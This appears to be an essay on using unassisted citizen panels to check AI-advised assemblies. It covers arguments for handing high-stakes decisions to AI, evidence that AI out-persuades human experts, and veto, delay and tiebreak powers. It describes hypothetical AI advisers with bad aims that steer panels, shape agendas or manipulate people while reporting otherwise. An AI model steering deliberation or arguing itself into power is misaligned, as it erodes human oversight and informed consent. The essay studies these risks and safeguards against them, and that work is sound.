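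Step 1 is also too strong. A control group shows what difference an adviser makes even if its members reason worse. A rough check can catch an error in a better instrument. A shopper who can't multiply 38 by 47 in her head can still see that 17,860 is far too high and that she must have pressed a wrong key on her calculator.

### The case for handing over decisions

In the June 2026 essay *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog accepts something like the reliability argument and goes much further. He thinks AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions themselves, because they could surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed. Developers can try to make an AI compassionate and honest, whereas evolution did not design humans to be good. A superintelligent AI could also handle problems that people might be unable to solve, such as dividing up space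 without a wasteful race for it. If technology advances very quickly, some decisions may be needed faster than any human can make them.

Like MacAskill, he thinks today's values probably contain serious moral mistakes, so he wants AI systems that do moral philosophy and change their priorities when they find good arguments, rather than systems that preserve today's values. He thinks keeping people in charge with AI advice would not be enough, because they would ignore any advice they found strange. He compares a human veto to giving "a rank amateur" a veto over the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

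The essay sets six conditions for handing over most critical decisions:

- People have strong evidence that the AI systems are not hiding other motives.
- The systems are good at philosophy, change their minds when they should, and sometimes hold moral views that people don't.
- They do not lock in whatever they happen to value at the time.
- Their preferences are stable and consistent, which he thinks is not true of current models.
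- They are immensely more intelligent than people.
- They have made good low-stakes decisions, for example in running a company, and have then spent a period advising people on high-stakes ones.

These conditions still require a lot of human judgment. For example, he suggests testing whether an AI is good at philosophy by asking professional philosophers whether it is better than the best humans. The advisory period would also be a natural time to run assisted and unassisted panels side by side. His conditions even require some divergence between the two, since an adviser that always agreed with unassisted people would have no moral views of its own. If he is right, a large gap between the panels may be a sign that the AI meets one of them.

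Many people would object that handing over decisions to AI disenfranchises humanity. Bentham's Bulldog replies that if almost all future beings are digital, as MacAskill also expects, keeping power in human hands would disenfranchise far more beings. One way to hand over decisions would be to give digital minds political rights and let them outvote humans. Humans could keep control of the solar system while AI decided what happens further away. Bentham's Bulldog also finds it plausible that democratic participation matters mainly because it leads to good decisions. Societies already elect representatives to decide for them, and few people object that children can't vote.

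The point about numbers is serious if digital minds can suffer or flourish. But it is a better argument for giving digital minds votes than for rule by a few wise AI systems, which need not represent other digital beings any more than a human dictator represents humans. Giving digital minds votes also creates a problem, because whoever can afford to copy the most minds could win every election.

The proposed division of territory doesn't help the assembly, because its question concerns what happens outside the solar system. The comparison with children and representatives leaves out that children grow up and voters can remove representatives. Bentham's Bulldog partly answers this objection by recommending that an early handover be reversible through a legal process something like a constitutional convention.

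### Questions without an answer key

The arithmetic about 99 percent accuracy assumed that the questions had right answers and that someone could count how many the adviser got right. Moral questions have no agreed set of right answers, as one of the essay's examples shows. Under totalism, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's welfare, but under critical-level views, an extra life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some threshold.

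Suppose settlers could create either 1,000 billion lives with a welfare of 2 each, or 20 billion lives with a welfare of 50 each. The totals are 2,000 billion and 1,000 billion, so a totalist prefers the larger population. On a view that subtracts a threshold of 5 from each life's welfare, each life in the larger population counts as −3, so creating that population is worse than creating nobody. Two advisers who held these different views could recommend opposite policies without making any errors of logic or fact.

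Without an answer key, nobody can measure how often an adviser is right about such questions. This makes step 2 of the reliability argument hard to establish, but it is no reason to think that people are better judges, because the unassisted panel has no answer key either.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a sequel published by Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog gives a perhaps 60 percent chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He describes two ways to do it. In the first, philosophers could select AI systems slightly better than themselves, since people can usually recognise better philosophy than they can write. Those systems could then select still better ones, and so on. In the second, proposed by the researcher Carl Shulman, developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways, find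 out which does best on questions with checkable answers, and then trust that system on philosophy.

The ladder could pass on mistakes. If each of ten generations had a 5 percent chance of adopting a bad standard that all later ones inherited, the chance of at least one such mistake would be about 40 percent. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him for Forethought, doubts that repeated self-evaluation works as well as it needs to. Shulman's plan has a firmer starting point, but a method that is excellent for physics may not settle whether to accept the critical-level threshold. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that getting ethics right may depend on starting with the right intuitions.

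### Good philosophy and persuasive philosophy

In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Wei Dai argues that a good long-term future depends on answering many hard philosophical questions correctly, and that people understand philosophical reasoning much less well than mathematical reasoning. If they understood it better, they might be able to build an AI that distinguishes good arguments from merely persuasive ones. Until then, training an AI by rewarding the philosophy people find convincing may make it very good at convincing them.

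Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, was more hopeful in the discussion under the post. He suggested that an AI that follows its overseers' wishes could hold back questions that might corrupt their values until it had helped them work out which questions those were. Dai replied that working this out is itself a hard philosophical problem, so the AI may not be much help. He also expected companies to invest more in technical ability than in philosophy, because customers want it more. Shah guessed that AI might instead narrow the gap between the two, since humans are barely capable of philosophy, which leaves more room for improvement, but he called this intuition fragile. In a 2026 interview with Forethought, Dai discussed whether AI's wisdom will inevitably lag behind its skill in coding, mathematics and science.

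Under Dai's argument, unassisted people have no special authority, because they can also mistake a persuasive argument for a good one. But a large gap between the panels is harder to dismiss as human error, since nobody can yet show that the adviser's arguments were good.

AI is already more persuasive than human experts, at least in writing. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further the AI moved it.

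| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions, chose the policies themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then made 54 percent more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness did not improve significantly. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

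In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity. This is some evidence that people will act on moral advice from AI, although giving away part of a small bonus is easy. When the researchers offered participants another bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

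These results make an unassisted baseline more necessary. Inviting a brilliant human to argue the other side may not balance a persuasive adviser, because the brilliant humans in these experiments were less persuasive than the AI. Of the participants who at first opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human. The AI could do this for whatever position the experiment assigned, so a majority an assembly reaches with such an adviser is weak evidence until someone finds out how people vote without it.

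The same results make a baseline harder to protect. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting for everyone to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations. But organisers can't control what panel members read in the years before they are chosen, when anyone with an interest in settlement could be using AI to persuade the public. The change in opinion faded considerably in the months after a single conversation, but people may talk to AI every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. Both panels would also be affected if, as they warn could happen, the companies behind these systems tilted public debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

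The study tested text conversations between strangers, and people may respond differently to someone they know or can see. Limiting the AI to the speed and length of human replies removed its lead over the coached debaters. Organisers could set the same limits on the assembly's adviser, but not on every chatbot members use at home.

### Great ability with bad aims

An adviser can know the right answer and recommend another. Suppose 1,000 assemblies each have their own adviser. One adviser in ten has bad aims and always recommends the wrong answer, and the others are right 99 percent of the time. The unassisted panels are still right 70 percent of the time. The panels will disagree with the advisers in about 344 assemblies and be right in about 76 of those, or 22 percent, compared with 2 percent when every adviser is honest.

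Even if the honest advisers were perfect, the 22 percent would fall only to 21. Beyond a certain point, then, extra ability hardly affects whether people should worry about a disagreement, while better evidence about advisers' aims matters a great deal. The panels would still be wrong in most disagreements, so the possibility of bad aims is a reason to investigate a disagreement, not to side with the panel.

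Bentham's Bulldog agrees that nobody should hand power to an AI with bad aims. He expects it to become easier to tell whether we have solved this problem, joking that in 500 years we will either know or be dead. That may be true of an AI that wants to kill everyone, but an adviser that is slightly too keen on settlement could do its damage without leaving such clear evidence.

### Conclusions reached by human methods

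People may also care how they reach their moral conclusions. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) describes much of philosophy as extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. For example, people know what honesty requires between friends but not what it requires of a superintelligent adviser. Philosophers adjust their principles and intuitions until the two fit together, and they can do this in more than one way.

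Carlsmith asks whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to extend existing moral practice to this question, but people may still want the answer to come from their own way of extending that practice. If so, teaching ethics to an AI is less like teaching it mathematics, on which any intelligent species might agree, and more like raising it in a particular culture.

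When a panel departs from the adviser, the panel may not be in error. If the adviser refines the idea of a person in a way that humans never would, and concludes that copies of a digital mind share a single vote, it may have answered a slightly different question from the one the assembly asked.

However, the reply doesn't show that people have to do the deliberating. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was expressing his own views, expects a superintelligent AI to know better than we do how humans would extend their concepts. He worries more about whether it would be disposed to use that knowledge. An AI with that disposition might follow human methods more faithfully than a tired panel that has only a few weekends to deliberate. People also differ about how to reflect, so one panel's method won't be the one everyone would use.

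Unassisted panels could help test an AI adviser that far surpasses people. Before each panel meets, the AI would record a sealed prediction of the panel's vote and main reasons. If it were right about hundreds of panels, organisers could hold fewer of them and rely more on its predictions. Accurate predictions would still show only that the AI can predict what people conclude in a few weekends.

Carlsmith thinks AI systems can often be safe without perfectly human ideas, and that many philosophical mistakes do no lasting harm. But manipulation worries him, because advisers will find ways to influence people that nobody has thought about. An adviser whose idea of manipulation differed a little from ours could steer an assembly while sincerely reporting that it had not.

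### The November 2026 dispute and legitimacy

AI leaders argued publicly about handing decisions to AI in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. She also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" but would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

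Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should be okay with a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro's Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). Neither named Anthropic.

Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that society should not trade self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished an AI that governs from one that completes a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026).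 Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his previous remarks.

Amodei's distinction is useful because people can check the results of tasks like driving, such as crash rates, while governing includes deciding which results to want. Advice is harder to classify. Drafting a recommendation about digital settlers is a task, but if members approve whatever the adviser drafts, the adviser is close to governing. An assembly could then satisfy everyone who called for human control while contributing only its formal approval to the decision.

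Many people would consider such a decision illegitimate even if it were correct, because nobody bound by it understood the reasons. Bentham's Bulldog replies that nobody demands a public vote on which cancer treatments to develop. But patients and doctors largely agree on what they want from a treatment, and patients can compare survival rates without understanding the chemistry. People disagree about what they want from settlement, so they have a stronger claim to understand the reasoning.

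The demand is also less restrictive than it sounds, because people can often follow an argument they could never have found. Human experts understood the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture after an AI produced it. An unassisted panel could test the adviser's case for settlement by studying it without the adviser present and explaining it to outsiders. If intelligent people still can't follow it after months of work, society has to choose between trusting the adviser and waiting.

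### Truth, change and consent

Organisers can use an unassisted panel to test whether an adviser is right, to record how advice changes people's conclusions, or to find out whether people consent to a decision. A growing gap in ability between advisers and people affects each use differently.

The panel's value as a test of truth will shrink. It may soon have none for questions with checkable answers, because proof checkers and events are better tests. On moral questions, the panel can still expose an adviser's bad aims, as long as people who investigate can recognise what went wrong. It can no longer do this once the flaws in the adviser's arguments are too subtle for human checkers to find.

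A record of how opinions change doesn't depend on the panel members being right. If better advisers change opinions more, their effect becomes easier to detect. Under the assumptions that required seven panels per arm to detect a one-point difference, two per arm would be enough to detect a two-point difference. The danger to the record is AI influence on the unassisted panels, which makes early records especially valuable. If society later discovered a fault in an adviser it had trusted for decades, it could use those early records to decide which conclusions to reopen. A convention that met to take back power from AI would need the same information.

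Consent depends on understanding the proposal and being free from manipulation, not on being right, since a patient may refuse a treatment that would help her. As advisers become more persuasive, agreement from people who have just spent three weekends with one becomes weaker evidence of consent, so the unassisted panel's answer matters more.

The comparison with unassisted deliberation would matter most when people decide whether to hand over power to AI systems. Bentham's Bulldog expects that even a gradual handover would involve some deliberate steps, such as giving AI systems control of the legal system. If everyone who approves such a step has relied on those systems for advice, the advice may have partly shaped their approval. People could avoid this by asking unassisted panels to consider the step while humans can still understand what they would be giving up.

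Human consent may not be the only consent that counts. Abolishing slavery did not require slaveholders' agreement, and if digital minds have moral standing, a human refusal to share power with them would not settle whether it should be shared. An unassisted, all-human panel also has an interest in concluding that digital minds have no moral standing.

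## Advisory, veto and tiebreak powers

Suppose 70 percent of the assisted panel votes to permit digital settlement and 60 percent of the unassisted panel votes against it. Investigators have ruled out chance but can't fully explain the gap, and the governments that convened the assembly now have to decide. What happens next depends on how much power they gave the unassisted panel beforehand. They had five main options:

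- The panel can publish a separate opinion. The governments may permit settlement the same day, but the public will know that people without AI advice disagreed.
- The panel can require an answer. The governments may permit settlement once they have explained in public why they reject its objections.
- The panel can delay the decision for a fixed time, such as a year. After that, the governments may go ahead if they still want to.
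- The panel can break a tie. A vote of 70 to 30 is not a tie, so settlement goes ahead.
- The panel can block the decision. Settlement does not go ahead unless a later unassisted panel accepts it.

An unassisted panel can use powers to delay or block only against a proposal that the assisted panel has approved. If an adviser steered the assisted panel into rejecting settlement, an unassisted panel that favoured settlement would have nothing to block, though it could still publish its opinion and demand an answer.

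### Opinions and answers

Ireland has tried the duty to answer nationally. In 2012 its parliament, the Oireachtas, set up a Constitutional Convention of 66 citizens chosen by lot, 33 politicians and a chair. The government had to respond to each recommendation within four months and give a date for any referendum on those it accepted, according to the Oireachtas' *Report of the Convention on the Constitution* (2013).

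The government answered all nine of the Convention's reports, as a minister's reply published by the Oireachtas (2016) notes, but some answers came long after the deadline. politicalreform.ie's *Final report card on the government's reactions to the Irish Constitutional Convention* (2016) found that the government had accepted 17 percent of the recommendations and rejected another 17 percent. Its most common response, at 41 percent, was to leave the matter to a future government. politicalreform.ie's *What happens after a citizens assembly* (2018) found at least some progress in eight of the Convention's ten areas.

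Walsh (2020), in *Deliberation in Constitutional Amendment*, traced all 28 recommendations for constitutional change made by Ireland's Convention and Citizens' Assembly and found that only three led to an amendment. The two famous ones are same-sex marriage, which voters approved in 2015 after the Convention backed it, and abortion reform, which they approved in 2018 after the Assembly of 99 citizens and a chair backed it. The third removed the offence of blasphemy. Walsh suggests these recommendations succeeded because the public was already interested in the change and it did not threaten anything the parliamentary majority was deeply committed to. When 85 percent of the Convention voted for stronger economic, social and cultural rights, the government worried about the cost and proposed sending the report to a committee, which had held no hearings when Walsh wrote.

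A government can also accept a recommendation and then weaken it. A later Irish assembly wanted the constitution to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care at home and in the wider community. The government instead offered voters a text under which the state would only "strive to support" care, and only within families (Glennon, 2024, *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland*). In March 2024, 73.9 percent voted against it (*"No" in referendums on gender equality*). Nobody knows how the assembly's own wording would have done. An unassisted panel should therefore be able to say publicly whether the final text still matches what it approved.

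East Belgium, the country's small German-speaking region, has stricter rules for following up. Since 2019 a law has provided for regular citizens' assemblies and a permanent Citizens' Council of people who have served on them. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) notes that the assemblies' recommendations are not binding, but that parliament must debate them twice within a year. Assembly members can attend and question the politicians. *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact* reports that parliament adopted 41 recommendations from the first four assemblies, in whole or in modified form, and gave detailed reasons when it did not act on one. That count may overstate the assemblies' influence, because some of the 45 recommendations on housing went into reforms that were already under way, according to Mehr Demokratie's *45 ideas on the future of housing*.

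*Policy impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) found that the government had implemented 20 percent of the convention's recommendations and another 51 percent in modified form, and had responded better to the more detailed ones. A detailed recommendation such as "No launch until a recall system has passed a five-year test" is harder to brush aside than a general one such as "proceed with caution".

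These precedents differ from an AI-free panel in two important ways. First, when an Irish government ignores a recommendation, the law usually stays as it was, but ignoring an objection to settlement means launching the settlers. The decision to settle should therefore not take effect until governments have published their answer to the objection. Second, Irish ministers had to answer without chatbots. An AI adviser can write a fluent reply to any objection in seconds, so having to answer will put less pressure on governments than it used to. The unassisted panel could meet once more to vote on whether the reply deals with its objection, and publish the result.

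### Delay

Britain's House of Lords, the unelected chamber of parliament, could once veto almost any bill. The Parliament Act of 1911 left it able only to delay most bills, and a second act in 1949 shortened that delay. The House of Commons can now override the Lords by passing the same bill in two successive sessions, which takes at least 13 months according to the Institute for Government's *The Parliament Acts*. Only seven bills have become law this way, but the threat of an override also matters. On three other occasions, the Lords agreed to a bill after the Commons began passing it for the second time.

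Delaying a bill can keep it from becoming law, as happened with a bill to legalise assisted dying in England and Wales. The Commons passed it by 23 votes in 2025. Members of the Lords then proposed more than 1,200 amendments, and the bill ran out of time in April 2026. Lord Falconer, who supported it, blamed "pure obstructionism by a small number" (Euronews, 2026). When an almost identical bill came back to the Commons in September, members rejected it by 286 votes to 270, according to Newsday's *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying in England* (2026).

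This reversal shows that a delay can change a decision, but not that the later decision was better. The bill would have passed if nine of those who voted no had voted yes. One member who changed sides, Janet Daby, said she had never been entirely comfortable with her earlier vote, which is the kind of second thought a delay should allow. But a few unelected people had also used up the time for a bill that the elected chamber had twice backed.

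An assembly would need to change the Lords' rules before borrowing them. England and Fox (2026), in *The assisted dying bill*, explain that a bill counts as rejected if the Lords fail to finish with it, so they can't block it permanently just by delaying. But an ordinary member who sponsors a bill can't make the Commons find time to pass it again, so an assembly should fix the date of the second vote in advance. The bill must also stay almost identical when the Commons passes it again. The Commons can suggest amendments alongside it, but the Lords have never accepted one. A delay over settlement would be more useful if the panels could spend it improving the proposal, for example by adding the recall system.

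The Commons gets the last word because voters elected it. That reason doesn't carry over to the panels either, since organisers draw both by lot from the same pool and neither has the better democratic claim. The assisted panel may also spend the year's delay consulting the same adviser. So, unlike a cooling-off period for individuals, this delay needs to bring in something new, such as the other panel's reasons or independent checks of the adviser's claims.

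### Ties

Exact ties are rare. Even if every member voted by coin toss, an assembly of 100 would split evenly only about 8 percent of the time. Organisers could treat any margin below five percentage points as a tie, which would have covered the September vote on assisted dying.

A tiebreak is still poor protection against steering. The more an adviser moves opinion, the less likely a close vote becomes, so the unassisted panel is less likely to decide the outcome when members most need a check. Organisers could instead require a larger majority whenever the panels disagree. British Columbia required 60 percent in a referendum on a citizens' assembly's plan for a new electoral system, and the plan failed with 58 percent (Courant, 2021, *Citizens’ Assemblies for Referendums and Constitutional Reforms*). But a 60 percent rule would not stop the 70 percent majority for settlement. Tiebreaks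 suit routine decisions, where either answer is tolerable and someone has to choose.

### What a veto costs

A veto stops good decisions as well as bad ones. Take 1,000 invented proposals, of which 800 are good and 200 are bad:

1. The assisted panel passes 95 percent of the good proposals and 10 percent of the bad ones. That makes 760 good decisions and 20 bad ones.
2. The unassisted panel vetoes 25 percent of the good proposals it receives and 60 percent of the bad ones. It blocks 190 good decisions and 12 bad ones.
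3. The remaining decisions are 570 good ones and 8 bad ones.

The veto cuts bad decisions from 2 percent of all proposals to 0.8 percent, and good decisions from 76 percent to 57 percent. Per 1,000 proposals, it prevents 12 bad decisions and loses 190 good ones, so it is worthwhile only if a bad decision does more than about 16 times as much harm as losing a good one.

The calculation assumes that among bad proposals, and likewise among good ones, the unassisted panel's chance of vetoing a proposal doesn't depend on whether the assisted panel passed it. This may be wrong in either direction. If both panels make the same human mistakes, the unassisted panel will tend to miss the bad proposals that the assisted panel passed. If the adviser steered the assisted panel into passing them, people who never met the adviser may catch more of them than the calculation assumes. The table shows how these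 and other changes affect the result.

| Case | Bad decisions prevented | Good decisions lost | A bad decision must cost at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 12 | 190 | 16 times as much |
| Shared mistakes: the panel vetoes only 30% of the bad proposals it receives | 6 | 190 | 32 times |
| Steering: it vetoes 90% of them | 18 | 190 | 11 times |
| Only half of all proposals are good | 30 | 119 | 4 times |
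| A better adviser: the assisted panel passes only 1% of bad proposals | 1.2 | 190 | 158 times |

Delay is often better than a veto. Suppose the unassisted panel objects to the same 190 good and 12 bad proposals, but can only hold them up for a year. The assisted panel reconsiders them, passes 171 of the good ones again and drops 6 of the bad ones. If a year's delay does a twentieth as much harm as losing a good decision, the total harm is 19 + 171/20, or about 28 lost good decisions. Delay is then better than no check once a bad decision does about 5 times as much harm as losing a good one, while a veto becomes better than delay only at about 27 times. These figures depend on the assisted panel reconsidering well, because if it passed everything again, the delay would stop none of the bad proposals.

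### When to allow a veto

An irreversible decision can easily exceed such a ratio. Nobody could recall settlers who should never have left, whereas a parliament can repeal a bad tax after two years. A mistaken veto of settlement may delay it by only a few years, because a later panel can lift the veto.

That advantage disappears if the opportunity will not come back. If a rival is about to launch, for example, refusing permission may be as final as granting it. A veto also looks worse when the present situation is harmful. Suppose the proposal would free digital minds whose owners mistreat them. If wrongly blocking it did 10 units of harm and wrongly passing it did 100, the ratio of harms would be only 10, and the veto in the original example would do more harm than good.

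The House of Lords kept an absolute veto over bills that would prolong a parliament beyond five years, so members of the Commons can't extend their own time in office without the Lords' consent. The same reasoning supports giving unassisted panels a veto over steps that would give AI systems more power, because the AI adviser may have an interest in the result. On other decisions, it would usually be enough for panels to have a right to an answer and the power to impose a limited delay.

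### How the panel's power can fail

Whoever sets the agenda can keep important decisions from the unassisted panel. Governments might divide settlement into a research budget, a test flight and a launch licence, each of which looks harmless alone. Ireland's parliament chose most of the topics for its assemblies, though the Convention could add its own and took up economic and social rights this way. In East Belgium, politicians may suggest topics but the Citizens' Council chooses them, a feature that Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Ostbelgien Model* highlights. A similar council of former unassisted panel members could decide which proposals need a panel and insist on treating several small steps as one decision. This council would also have to work without AI, or the AI adviser could influence the agenda through the council.

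A veto also gives outsiders a reason to try to influence the panel. A company planning its own launch might want to block everyone else's. If a veto takes 26 of 50 votes and 22 members already object, the company needs to win over only four people. The secret ballot makes this harder, and organisers can make it harder still by drawing a new panel for each decision and keeping members' names secret until they have voted. They should also set a deadline after which the proposal goes ahead unless a majority has voted to stop it. Otherwise a few members could block it by prolonging the debate, as Falconer accused some of the Lords of doing.

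The opposite danger is that the unassisted panel stops objecting. The Lords already hold back in some cases, under a convention dated by tutor2u to the late 1940s that they should not block legislation for which a government won a mandate at the last election. An unassisted panel might come to defer to a famous AI adviser in the same way. If it let through half of all proposals without examining them, it would prevent 6 bad decisions instead of 12. It would also lose half as many good ones, so the ratio would stay at 16 and a review of the veto's harms and benefits might miss the problem. The rule that members vote before they learn the assisted panel's result offers some protection. Organisers could also occasionally include a practice proposal with a serious planted flaw, and tell members beforehand that they sometimes do this.

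Vetoes from ignorance are probably the most harmful failure. The unassisted panel might have misunderstood many of the 190 lost decisions. To prevent this, members could write down their objections after a first vote, read a reply that human experts have checked, and vote again. Only the second vote would count as a veto. If it blocked 5 percent of the good proposals and 50 percent of the bad ones, the veto would lose 38 good decisions and prevent 10 bad ones. The veto would then be worthwhile if a bad decision did only about 4 times as much harm as losing a good one. The reply could also steer members, so someone who opposes the proposal should help write it.

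### Values and technical findings

Many mistaken vetoes would concern facts, so organisers might limit the panel's power to questions of value. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a forum post from August 2026, makes a similar distinction for assemblies that help govern AI. It argues that citizens should not diagnose technical incidents, because that takes speed and specialist knowledge, and the details may be dangerous to share. It says officials should instead handle emergencies within limits that an assembly set in advance, and an assembly can later review whether they acted legitimately.

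In the case of digital settlement, whether a signal could recall the ships is a technical question, and how much risk humanity should accept for the sake of the settlers' future lives is a question of value. Engineers would learn very little from an unassisted panel's vote on the signal. The panel's vote on the risk would give governments information that no engineer can measure, unless an adviser's moral judgment is so much better that the panel's deserves no weight.

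Most real decisions involve both technical questions and questions of value. The assisted dying bill applied to people expected to die within six months. During the September debate, Zubir Ahmed, a surgeon and member of parliament, said of such predictions, "I am as often wrong as I am right." How many wrong predictions the law should tolerate is a question of value, but a person can't answer it sensibly without knowing how often doctors are wrong, which is a technical question.

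The panel could handle this by setting its limits before anyone gives it an estimate. It might vote that settlement may proceed only if the chance of a war among the settlers is below 1 percent. Experts independent of the adviser would then estimate that chance. An estimate of 0.3 percent would meet the panel's condition, while one of 4 percent would block the launch. If the adviser estimated 0.5 percent and the experts 4 percent, they would have to settle the disagreement with evidence, not a panel vote. If nobody could give a useful estimate, the panel would have to decide whether to take a risk of unknown size, which is again a question of value.

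Confining a veto to value judgments in this way makes sense, but the weaker powers should cover factual questions too. Members may notice that a technical report omits what happens if the signal fails, even if they could not work out the answer themselves. They should be free to publish that concern and demand a reply. A factual objection could also justify a short delay while experts check it, and the delay would end if they found the objection mistaken.

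Someone also has to decide which questions are technical. Governments in a hurry to launch could call 1 percent a "standard engineering tolerance" and take the choice of limit away from the panel. An AI adviser could do the same less visibly by presenting a judgment about acceptable risk as the result of a calculation. The council of former members should therefore classify the questions after hearing from experts, and publish its reasons. If the council can't separate the value judgment from the technical finding, the panel should keep the power to delay the decision but not to block it.
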